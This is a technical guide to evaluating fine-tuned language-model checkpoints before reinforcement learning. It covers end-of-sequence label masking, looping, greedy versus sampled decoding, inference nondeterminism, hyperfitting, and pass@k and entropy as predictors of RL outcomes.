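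The first 2 is the real end of the reply and the other two are padding. In the Transformers library, the component that assembles batches for this kind of training copies the inputs to make the labels and then replaces padding tokens with −100, as explained in Hugging Face's *Data Collator*. If it identifies padding by token ID, the labels become

41, 87, 19, −100, −100, −100

The model is then not trained to produce token 2 after token 19. If the evaluation uses the same labels, the held-out loss can fall normally even though the model still cannot stop.

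Users have run into this fault repeatedly. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a developer described a fine-tuned model that always wrote until it reached the length limit. Another user who had the same problem traced it to this masking. Suggestions in the thread include adding a separate padding token or using a different component to assemble the batches. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, an early TRL guide, warned against using the same token for padding and the end of a sequence.

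Using the same token for padding and end-of-sequence isn't always harmful. In prudant's *pad_token and eos_token are the same*, a Qwen team member replied that any ID can serve as padding in theory, as long as the masking code identifies which tokens are padding. It can do this by recording where the padding starts instead of searching for the token.

The fault doesn't always show in the replies either. PereLluis13, in *PAD token set to EOS*, asked about a released model that still seemed able to end its turns, although its training recipe appeared to mask the end token in this way. The model may have kept this ability from earlier training. Clean endings in the greedy samples therefore don't prove that the labels are right.

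Several other mistakes cause the same symptom. On GitHub, vwxyzjn reported in *Learning to generate EOS tokens* that TRL sometimes failed to add an end token to the training examples. Truncation can also remove the end token from long demonstrations, and the model may then stop properly after short answers but not after long ones.

The model can also produce the correct end token while the software is set to stop at a different one. Some base models come with a chat template that ends turns with one token and a tokenizer that lists another, so Hugging Face advises developers to match the end token to the template. The documentation for Forgather, a machine-learning tool, recommends printing the stop tokens in the model's generation settings as the quickest check.

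A developer can separate these cases in a few minutes. If the raw output contains the end-of-turn token and then continues, the generation settings are wrong. If the token is absent, the developer can print the labels of a short training example and a long one. A label of −100 at the real end of an example points to masking, while a missing token points to preprocessing or truncation.

The held-out loss on the end-of-turn token alone directly measures how well the model has learned to stop, provided the evaluation mask includes the real ends of replies. An average loss of 9 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001, which means the model has hardly learned to stop. At 0.2 nats, the typical probability is about 0.8, so the fault is probably elsewhere.

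### Turning reading into counts

Reading the samples reveals faults that nobody thought to count, but people are poor at remembering how many prompts the last checkpoint looped on. Recording four simple counts for each checkpoint makes it possible to compare them.

A reply ends properly if the model produces the end-of-turn token before the length limit. A program can compute the share of such replies from the saved stop reasons. This share doesn't measure whether replies are complete, so a reply that stops after three words still counts.

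To measure the share of replies that loop, the developer needs a rule for what counts as looping. Wang and colleagues found the longest passage that occurs more than once in a reply and counted it as a fault if it was longer than both 100 characters and 10% of the human-written reference reply. They used this rule to penalise repetition during RL, but it also works as a test. When a prompt has no reference reply, the developer can use a typical length for that kind of prompt instead. vLLM, a program for running language models, also has settings that detect repeating patterns of tokens. Any such rule will sometimes flag a song's chorus or a block of code, so someone should read the flagged replies.

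The median number of tokens is the best measure of a typical reply's length. If nine replies have 200 tokens and one runs on to 4,000, the mean is 580 but the median is still 200. The long reply is already counted in the share of replies that failed to end.

The number of distinct openings counts the different three-word sequences that begin responses in the pool. Counts are comparable only when they come from the same prompts, because a larger pool will naturally have more distinct openings.

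The table below is an invented example with 100 prompts and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The last column gives the same counts for demonstrators' replies to these prompts.

| | Base model | Step 200 | Step 600 | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that end properly | 6 | 91 | 97 | 100 |
| Replies that loop | 38 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Median length (tokens) | 2,048 | 160 | 145 | 150 |
| Distinct openings | 96 | 71 | 22 | 74 |

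Most of the change in format happens by step 200. The later checkpoint ends more replies and loops less. However, it also begins far more replies the same way, even though the demonstrators' openings vary. This might be harmless, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely opening, even if several are almost equally likely. A few random samples would show whether the model still produces other openings.

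Small differences can arise by chance. Between steps 200 and 600, the number of replies that end properly rises by six. This could mean that six replies improved and none got worse, or that nine improved and three got worse. If each changed reply was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the first would happen about once in 32 times, and one at least as uneven as the second about once in seven. The developer should therefore record which replies improved and which got worse, as well as the total.

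Finding no faults is weaker evidence than it seems. If none of 60 replies loops, the true rate for similar prompts could still be about 5%, because a model with that rate would produce no loops on 60 independent prompts about 5% of the time. A 5% rate would be a serious problem for a chat model with many users. A program can count such faults across several hundred prompts with little extra work, while a person reads only a sample of the replies.

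### Comparing two checkpoints blind

Counts don't measure which of two well-formed answers is clearer or more useful, but a person can judge this by reading the replies side by side without knowing which checkpoint generated them. A reader who knows that one set comes from the newest run, or from a run testing an idea they favour, may judge it more generously.

A script shows the reader a prompt and both replies, side by side in random order. The reader picks the better reply or declares a tie, and writes a few words about why. The script reveals which checkpoint wrote each reply only after the last prompt. It should skip pairs with identical text. It should also hide the special tokens, because the reader has already checked the markup and visible differences in it could identify a checkpoint. The companion resources to Lambert's book include a library for comparing replies from different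 training stages.

The written reasons are often more useful than the score. If a reader prefers one checkpoint on 20 prompts and gives "shorter" as the reason on 15 of them, the developer has learned mostly about length. Showing a few pairs twice with the sides swapped also helps. If the reader often changes the verdict, the differences are too small for that reader to judge reliably.

Suppose 40 prompts give 10 ties, 20 wins for the new checkpoint and 10 for the old one. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. This result can justify a larger comparison, but on its own it would be a weak reason to replace the default checkpoint.

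### Why greedy replies can change between runs

The same checkpoint may give different greedy replies to the same prompt, although in theory the reply should always be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) sampled 1,000 replies from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens per reply. The prompt each time was the same request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

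All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences appeared later.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of terms to compute each token, and if the top two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, so the model continues from a different token.

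Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order changes. Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), and the results were identical to the last bit. They found that the common explanation, that a GPU does many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, isn't the main reason.

The order changes because the server processes several requests together as a batch, and the GPU code divides up the additions differently for large and small batches to stay fast. A reply can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time, which the user can't see or control. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant code with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

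The fix made generation slower, though the difference hardly matters for a small prompt pool. With an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

A developer who doesn't want to install special code can get most of the benefit by running the prompts one at a time on a machine with no other users, which keeps the batch size at one. At 50 tokens a second, 60 replies of 300 tokens take six minutes. Prefix caching, which reuses calculations from earlier prompts, should be off because it changes how the software divides up the work. The hardware and software versions must also stay the same, since either can change the rounding.

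Where this isn't possible, such as on a shared server, the developer can run one checkpoint twice and compare the replies. If 12 of 60 replies differ between the two runs, a similar number of differences between two checkpoints is no evidence that the model changed. The four counts should change much less than the wording, because most of these differences are between two acceptable phrases.

For an individual prompt, the developer finds the first token at which the two replies differ and uses the saved probabilities to check how close the choice was. If the earlier checkpoint gave its token 50.1% and the alternative 49.8%, rounding or a tiny change in the weights could explain the switch. If it gave them 95% and 2%, training has changed the probabilities substantially, and the new reply is worth reading carefully.

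## What greedy samples hide

A greedy sample is only one of the replies a checkpoint could write, and users may rarely see it because most chat software draws tokens at random. A developer who reads only greedy samples may underrate a checkpoint that loops only under greedy decoding. They may also overrate one that writes almost the same reply every time, even with random sampling, because they can't see this from one good reply per prompt.

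### The greedy reply can be an unlikely one

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable reply, as in the earlier "Yes" and "No" example, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.40, or B, with probability 0.35. The most probable continuation has probability 0.10 after A and 0.90 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a reply with a total probability of 0.04, although the best reply starting with B has a probability of 0.315.

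Random sampling at temperature 1 has no such bias. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, drawing each token according to its probability produces each full reply with exactly the probability the model assigns it. In this example, ten random samples have a 98% chance of including the B reply at least once, but only a 34% chance of including the greedy reply at least once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that random sampling can find passages more probable than the greedy one, and gives this as one reason to use it when testing whether a model can reproduce a book.

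A greedy reply can also show behavior that most sampled replies don't. Suppose a model responds to a vague request by asking for clarification 30% of the time, always starting with "Could". The other 70% of the time it answers directly, starting with "Sure", "Here", "First" or "You" equally often. Each of these four openings has a probability of only 17.5%, so greedy decoding picks "Could" and the developer sees a request for clarification, even though most users get a direct answer.

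Searching harder for the most probable reply doesn't solve this. Beam search extends several partial replies at each step and keeps the most probable ones, so it usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding. But *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) lists many studies in which a wider search produced worse text, and notes that exact search performs very badly. Many researchers blame a bias in the models toward short outputs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* objects more fundamentally that choosing the most probable text is the right rule only if all replies but one exact wording are equally wrong, so that a misplaced comma is as bad as nonsense.

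### Why greedy decoding repeats itself

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) is the standard reference on repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured each text's perplexity under GPT-2 itself, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model.

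| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" found that greedy text was far more predictable than human text. Plain random sampling produced text that was too unpredictable and often incoherent, because there are tens of thousands of improbable tokens and sampling picks one of them too often. The paper introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Many chat systems now use it under the name top-p.

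Loops are hard to leave once they start. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, and this held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. Greedy decoding can leave a loop only if a token that breaks the repetition becomes the most probable.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" suggested that greedy decoding loops because of the nature of language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps turning to less predictable words, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. On this view, larger models with the same next-token objective were unlikely to stop looping. That prediction has held up only partly, because looping became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved.

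Looping has since returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a reply as looping if the same 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature, while several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little.

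Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, the looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy replies, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the teacher model that generated its demonstrations. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

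The gap between student and teacher matters for a warm-up, because a student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, and describe two ways these errors could cause it.

Greedy decoding can make a student model repeat itself when a useful step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one is easy. Suppose that at one point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others that are correct in other problems. It minimizes its training loss by dividing the 70% equally among the five steps, which gives each 14%, and keeping 30% for restating the fact. Under greedy decoding, the teacher would take the correct step, but the student restates the fact.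 This leaves the student in almost the same position, so it restates the fact again.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with small models that had to find a path through a graph with five branches. The training examples showed the correct step 70% of the time and a return to the start 30%. The trained models looped heavily at low temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the looping, but the models then chose the right branch only about as often as they would by chance.

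In the second, several next steps are equally good, but small errors make the model slightly prefer one of them. When a similar choice comes up later, the model tends to make the same error, and greedy decoding turns that slight preference into the same choice every time. Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

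### Telling a decoding problem from a model problem

To find out whether a loop depends on greedy decoding, the developer can draw random samples for the same prompt from the same checkpoint, at the temperature the product will use. If these also loop, greedy decoding is not the only cause, and the next step is to inspect the labels, the demonstrations and the training settings. If they don't, users are unlikely to see the loop often. Ten samples without a loop are only rough evidence, since the true rate of looping could still be as high as about 26%.

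Clean random samples don't prove that the model has learned well. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer replies than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. The developer should also compare the length of the random samples with that of the demonstrations, since the fault that causes loops may also make replies run thousands of tokens too long.

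A second, more direct test is possible if the model that wrote the demonstrations (the teacher) is available. Pipis and colleagues took one of the student's solutions, cut it just before the final loop, and had the teacher continue it with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress without looping. Both models had the same text and the same decoding rule, so the difference must have come from the models. They reported this for one problem, but the test takes little enough compute to repeat on every loop in a prompt pool.

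Other greedy failures are ambiguous in the same way. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that when a greedy reply doesn't follow an instruction, the model may be unable to follow it, or greedy decoding may have missed a better reply that the model could easily have written. The paper instead draws several random samples and selects the one that best satisfies the instruction. A large improvement over the greedy reply means the model already had the ability to follow the instruction.

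A warm-up check is more useful if it records the share of samples that succeed as well as whether any did. A model that follows an instruction in one of eight samples has some ability for later training to build on, but most of its users would get a bad reply.

### Greedy against random decoding

Pipis and colleagues say that most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing the Hugging Face pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. Anyone who tests such a model only with greedy samples is using a setting its developers advise against.

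The choice between greedy decoding and random sampling matters much less on some tasks. *EVALOOOP* (2025) tested 13 models on short programming problems. In each round, a model wrote code and then summarised it, and the summary became the next round's task. The score was the average number of rounds, out of ten, that a model sustained. Averaged over five runs, greedy decoding scored 6.38 and random sampling 6.37. The paper's other experiments used greedy decoding because the results were easier to reproduce. But the two methods may succeed on different problems even when their averages match, so a greedy failure on one problem can still be misleading.

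The difference was large when people judged longer, open-ended text. In the hyperfitting study described below, human raters judged continuations by the same base Llama 3.1 8B model to be at least as good as the original text 25.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 38.5% with random sampling. Ordinary chat includes both short factual questions and long open-ended tasks, so the choice of decoder probably matters for some prompts in a pool and hardly at all for others.

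### Hyperfitting

Hyperfitting means training a model on a very small dataset until its training loss is close to zero. It makes held-out perplexity much worse but can make greedy text much better. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues trained several base models for 20 epochs on 2,000 fiction passages of 256 tokens each.

They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 texts from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Hired raters compared the model's continuation with the original and chose the better one or called them equal. Each comparison had three ratings. The table shows how often raters judged Llama 3.1 8B's continuation at least as good as the original. The last column gives lexical diversity, the number of different tokens divided by the total, for the last 96 tokens of the longer texts. The lengths include the 32-token opening.

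| Llama 3.1 8B | At least as good, 128 tokens | At least as good, 256 tokens | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, greedy | 35.0% | 25.6% | 34.5% |
| Original model, random | 50.5% | 38.5% | 57.0% |
| Hyperfitted model, greedy | 50.1% | 42.9% | 62.6% |

Hyperfitting raised the model's perplexity on the full original texts from 13.1 to 103. Its average entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%.

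Perplexity rose because the model had become overconfident. In one BBC text, the word after "Manchester" was "City". The original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%, so its loss on the word was 1.56 nats. The hyperfitted model gave "United" 92.8% and "City" 2.0%, for a loss of 3.91 nats.

Fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts shared a passage of more than ten tokens with the training data, so the models weren't simply copying it. When Carlsson and colleagues stopped the Llama model from copying longer passages, its rating on the longer texts fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

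However, most of the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B came from undoing the harm done by greedy decoding. On the longer texts, hyperfitting raised the rating by 17.3 percentage points, but random sampling from the original model raised it by 12.9 without any training. On the shorter texts, hyperfitting and random sampling were almost equal. Hyperfitting's advantage over random sampling on the longer texts was larger for the other two models in that comparison, at 13.2 points for TinyLlama 1.1B and 9.6 for DeepSeek 7B.

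The size of the effect also depended on the training data. In a separate round of ratings, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% after hyperfitting on news and 40.7% after hyperfitting on fiction. Shuffling the same training passages changed about 30% of the model's top predictions.

Hyperfitting also made the model worse in ways that the ratings didn't measure. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 65.4% to 58.9%. Raters chose the continuation they preferred, and they could prefer a fluent one that was false. In one published example, the hyperfitted model gave 1805 as the year the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified. The original model gave the correct year, 1804, but its continuation also included a false claim that a politician who died in 1806 had a role in the War of 1812.

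There is much less evidence for chat models. Carlsson and colleagues also hyperfitted the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 7B, but had them continue the same texts without a chat prompt and didn't collect human ratings. The lexical diversity of the Llama chat model rose from 55.7% to 62.0% on the longer texts, a much smaller gain than for the base model, probably because the chat version repeated itself less to begin with.

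### Why lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect

Hyperfitting and lowering the temperature both make a model more confident, but in a test on TinyLlama, only hyperfitting increased lexical diversity. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, hyperfitted one copy of the model and lowered the temperature of the original to about 0.59, which gave both nearly the same entropy. Across 30 texts of 256 tokens, lexical diversity was 0.68 for the hyperfitted model, while the original scored 0.40 both before and after its temperature was lowered.

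This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues appear to have used greedy decoding for the low-temperature model too. Temperature doesn't affect greedy replies, so the model's diversity could hardly have changed.

Hyperfitting also changed how the model ranked tokens. The hyperfitted model's top token differed from the original's in 43% of steps. In a sample of 256 steps, about 13% of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the original model. Li and colleagues tried to imitate the change by giving the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most a fixed increase in probability in every context, but this made repetition worse. Hyperfitting therefore seems to change which token the model prefers in a particular context, rather than just favouring certain words everywhere.

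The effect on repetition varied between models. In TinyLlama, the share of repeated two-token sequences fell from 0.59 to 0.14. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell only from 0.660 to 0.652, even though lexical diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.43.

The study's main measures count different and repeated tokens, so they don't measure coherence, accuracy or human preference. A second measure, MAUVE, compares generated text with human text and is close to 1 when the two are similar. Hyperfitted models usually scored above 0.8, but LLaMA-3.2-3B scored only 0.27 on fiction, with a lexical diversity of 0.65. It scored 0.91 on another set of stories with slightly lower diversity, so text with a varied vocabulary may still not resemble human writing.

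### Adding random samples to the check

A warm-up that repeats a small set of demonstrations many times is a milder form of hyperfitting. The model's greedy samples may improve while it loses other good ways to reply. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that random samples from a hyperfitted model may be almost identical, but they didn't test this. They compared replies to different prompts, which can vary even if the model has only one reply for each.

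The developer should draw several random samples for each prompt, using the finished product's temperature and top-p settings. Generating eight 300-token replies to each of 60 prompts takes 72 seconds at 2,000 tokens a second. For each prompt, a person can read the greedy reply and two of the random ones, and a program can check all eight random replies for loops, proper endings and length.

Sampling eight replies per prompt is useful for measuring variety, but it isn't the best way to estimate how often a fault occurs. Replies to the same prompt tend to fail together, so 480 prompts with one sample each would give a more precise rate than 60 prompts with eight.

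A simple measure of variety is the overlap between replies to the same prompt. For each pair of replies, the program divides the number of distinct three-word sequences that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If two replies each have 100 such sequences and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Identical replies have an overlap of 1. The developer averages the overlap over all pairs (28 for eight replies), then over prompts.

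The right amount of overlap between replies depends on the prompt. Replies to a question with one short answer should be similar, while eight nearly identical short stories would be a bad sign, so it is best to average the overlap separately for each kind of prompt and compare each average with an earlier checkpoint's. Someone should also read a few sets of replies, because the same advice in different words has a low overlap and incoherent text has an even lower one. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, plain random sampling produced texts that resembled one another less than human texts did, but many made little sense.

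The table shows how to read the two kinds of sample together.

| Greedy sample | Random samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Normal quality and length | The loop depends on greedy decoding, and users will rarely see it |
| Loops | No loops, but much longer than the demonstrations | The model hasn't learned some steps well, and randomness hides the loops |
| Loops | Loop too | A fault in the data, the labels or the training |
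| Good | Almost identical, even for open-ended prompts | The model has lost variety, which can also limit what it gains from RL |
| Good | Often incoherent or wrong | The temperature is too high, or the model's less probable choices are poor |

In the last case, the developer can repeat the random samples at a lower temperature. If the replies become good while still differing from one another, lowering the product's temperature may be enough. If they become good only when they nearly match the greedy reply, the checkpoint produces few other good replies.

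## Is the checkpoint ready for reinforcement learning?

A checkpoint is ready for reinforcement learning (RL) if it already succeeds at some of the training tasks some of the time and its random samples still include different approaches to them. Greedy accuracy doesn't measure either of these well. In experiments on mathematics and code, the checkpoint with the best answers before RL often didn't have the best answers afterward. Held-out loss and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k random samples is correct, usually predicted the outcome better.

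### What RL can learn from

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method for tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of g random replies, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then calculates an advantage for each reply i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

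Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the replies to a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

If a single reply has probability p of being correct, all g rewards are identical with probability p^g + (1 − p)^g. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one reply is correct | 2% | 8.3% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 98% |
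|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with identical rewards | 85% | 50% | 17% | 1% | 17% | 85% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) derives the 8.3% threshold, below which most groups of eight replies provide no training signal. The threshold falls to 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Larger groups help with hard problems, but halving the threshold takes about twice as many replies.

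If S of the g replies in a group are correct, the variance of their rewards is (S/g)(1 − S/g). The average variance over random groups is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the chance that a reply is correct. This average is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%, which fits the 20% to 80% range that many developers use to choose RL problems.

These formulas apply to one problem at a time, so a checkpoint's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose two checkpoints both have an average accuracy of 20%. The first solves each problem one time in five, so only 17% of its groups have identical rewards. The second always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, so all of its groups have identical rewards. A developer can measure the share of groups with mixed results by sampling a group of replies for each of a few hundred RL prompts and counting the groups that contain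 both correct and wrong answers.

### How to calculate pass@k

Pass@k also distinguishes these two checkpoints, although their pass@1, the average accuracy of a single random sample, is the same. With eight samples per problem, the first has an 83% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the second still solves only 20% of the problems.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, the developer draws n samples, where n is at least k, and counts the number of correct ones, c. The estimate is

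pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain only wrong answers. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, no such set exists and the estimate is 1. The developer averages the estimates over all the problems.

If two of eight samples are correct and k is 4, there are 70 ways to choose four samples, and 15 of them include only wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 2/8)⁴ gives 68%. It is too low on average because it allows the same sample to be drawn more than once.

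The samples should use the temperature and prompt format planned for RL, and the problems should have answers that are hard to guess. A model that guesses at random among four multiple-choice options has a pass@64 of almost 100%, although it has no solution method for RL to reinforce.

### Which measures predict the result of RL

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. The study varied the supervised fine-tuning each version of a model received, ran the same RL on every version, and compared the final results with measurements taken before RL.

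The main results come from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct. Both learned from mathematical solutions written by stronger models. For RL, the Llama models trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the Mistral models trained on the DeepScaleR collection. RL used GRPO with 16 replies per problem and no penalty for moving away from the warm-up model. Each run took up to five days, and RL was repeated at least four times for each warm-up.

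They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2025 and a set of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. They estimated pass@1 by averaging 64 attempts at each problem, and pass@64 from 256 attempts at each.

In one set of experiments, the demonstrations came from the same source but the number of examples and epochs varied. In another, every model trained for one epoch on a different selection from the source, such as the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the post-RL scores predicted from each measure and the actual scores.

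| Predictor | Llama, training varied | Mistral, training varied | Llama, data varied | Mistral, data varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after the warm-up | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The correlations for loss are positive because they compare predicted scores with actual ones. Higher held-out loss was associated with smaller gains from RL, and the researchers used this relationship to predict the final scores.

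Held-out loss wasn't a fair way to compare the data selections, because no single validation set suited all of them equally. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it depends on whether the answers are correct, not on their wording.

The individual runs show that accuracy after the warm-up can be a poor guide to results after RL. The Mistral models kept improving for up to four epochs of warm-up, but warming up for more than two epochs did not improve their results after RL. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during the warm-up than those trained on a random selection, but did worse after RL.

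In most of the experiments, however, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. These runs used the same amount of training, so they don't contradict the advice to use new demonstrations when there is enough computing time to train on more of them.

The correlations were calculated from few models. The experiments that varied the training used 16 and 10, and those that varied the data used 17 and 12. With ten models, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.6 to 0.98, and for 0.78 from about 0.3 to 0.95. The difference between the predictors may be clearer than these overlapping intervals suggest, because both were tested on the same models. The Llama correlation of 0.94 for varied data is an average over three groups with different training budgets, so each group had only about six models.

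Qwen3-4B was an exception. The warm-up greatly improved its accuracy, but RL afterward mostly gave results about the same as RL on the base model, or worse. Warming up on only the longest solutions did help, as did combining the longest with the shortest. The paper reports these runs as examples and excludes them from the correlations.

### Too much warm-up

Long training on the same demonstrations can cause entropy collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at most steps. Its random samples in response to a prompt then become almost identical, so RL has few different responses to compare.

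Aphale and Liu studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model. They trained it on 5,000 problems with worked solutions and ran GRPO from five points in this warm-up, each with three random seeds. They tested it on 40 problems from HumanEval+. The middle column gives the highest pass@10 reached during RL, estimated from 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a larger evaluation with 128 samples.

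| Epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

Across the 15 runs, the highest pass@10 during RL had a correlation of +0.69 with entropy before RL and −0.75 with pass@1 before RL. The checkpoint that was most accurate before RL did worst in RL.

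In the larger evaluation, the first and last checkpoints differ by about 4 percentage points after RL, not 32, and the second checkpoint is the best. The evidence that longer warm-up hurt this model is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it hurt. All five checkpoints had a lower pass@10 after RL than before, so even the best one lost the ability to solve some problems.

Pass@64 varied only between 89.7% and 93.2% before RL, so it could hardly separate the checkpoints. Measuring pass@k at several values of k is safer than relying on one, because at a very large k, a problem the model solves once in 64 attempts can score the same as one it solves often.

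Aphale and Liu explain the decline as a feedback loop. A model with little variety writes similar replies, so many groups get identical rewards, which leaves training little signal to correct the model. In one run from the last checkpoint, pass@1 on HumanEval+ fell to 2% during RL. At that accuracy, their formula gives identical rewards in 85% of groups. But RL used other programming problems, so 85% isn't a direct count of the training groups with identical rewards.

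The same warm-up didn't harm a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before RL was between 35% and 41%, well above the 8.3% threshold, and all four checkpoints tested improved slightly. Its most heavily trained checkpoint had an entropy of 0.185 nats, lower than the first-epoch Qwen checkpoint's, so a safe entropy for one model can't simply be applied to another.

In a more extreme case, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *When RL Fails after SFT*) trained EvoLM, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematical solutions for 2 or 32 epochs. The two checkpoints solved almost the same share of MATH-500 problems but differed greatly in entropy and in how much RL improved them.

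| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 pass@1 before RL | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra problems solved with several samples (points) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Average on eight benchmarks before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average on eight benchmarks after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |

Few developers would train for 32 epochs, and Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant to make the effect easy to see. Their tool-use experiment, on simulated customer service tasks, gave less clear results. RL from the less trained checkpoint led to higher scores on the shop tasks (78.3% against 70.3%) but lower scores on the airline tasks (16.1% against 19.9%).

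They also tried to repair the 32-epoch checkpoint before RL by averaging its weights with the base model's, then resetting a small number of units that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. Of the models compared, the repaired one had the lowest average accuracy before RL (5.4%) but the highest after it (17.5%), so choosing a starting checkpoint by its accuracy before RL would have ruled it out.

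### Why more entropy isn't always better

An untrained or badly trained model can also have high entropy, so entropy is useful only alongside a measure of success. An earlier EvoLM checkpoint had an entropy of 0.281 nats, higher than after two epochs, but its MATH-500 accuracy was only 9.7%. With several samples per problem (pass@k), it solved about 23% of the problems, compared with about 31% for the two-epoch checkpoint. Entropy alone would therefore favour the checkpoint with the lower pass@k.

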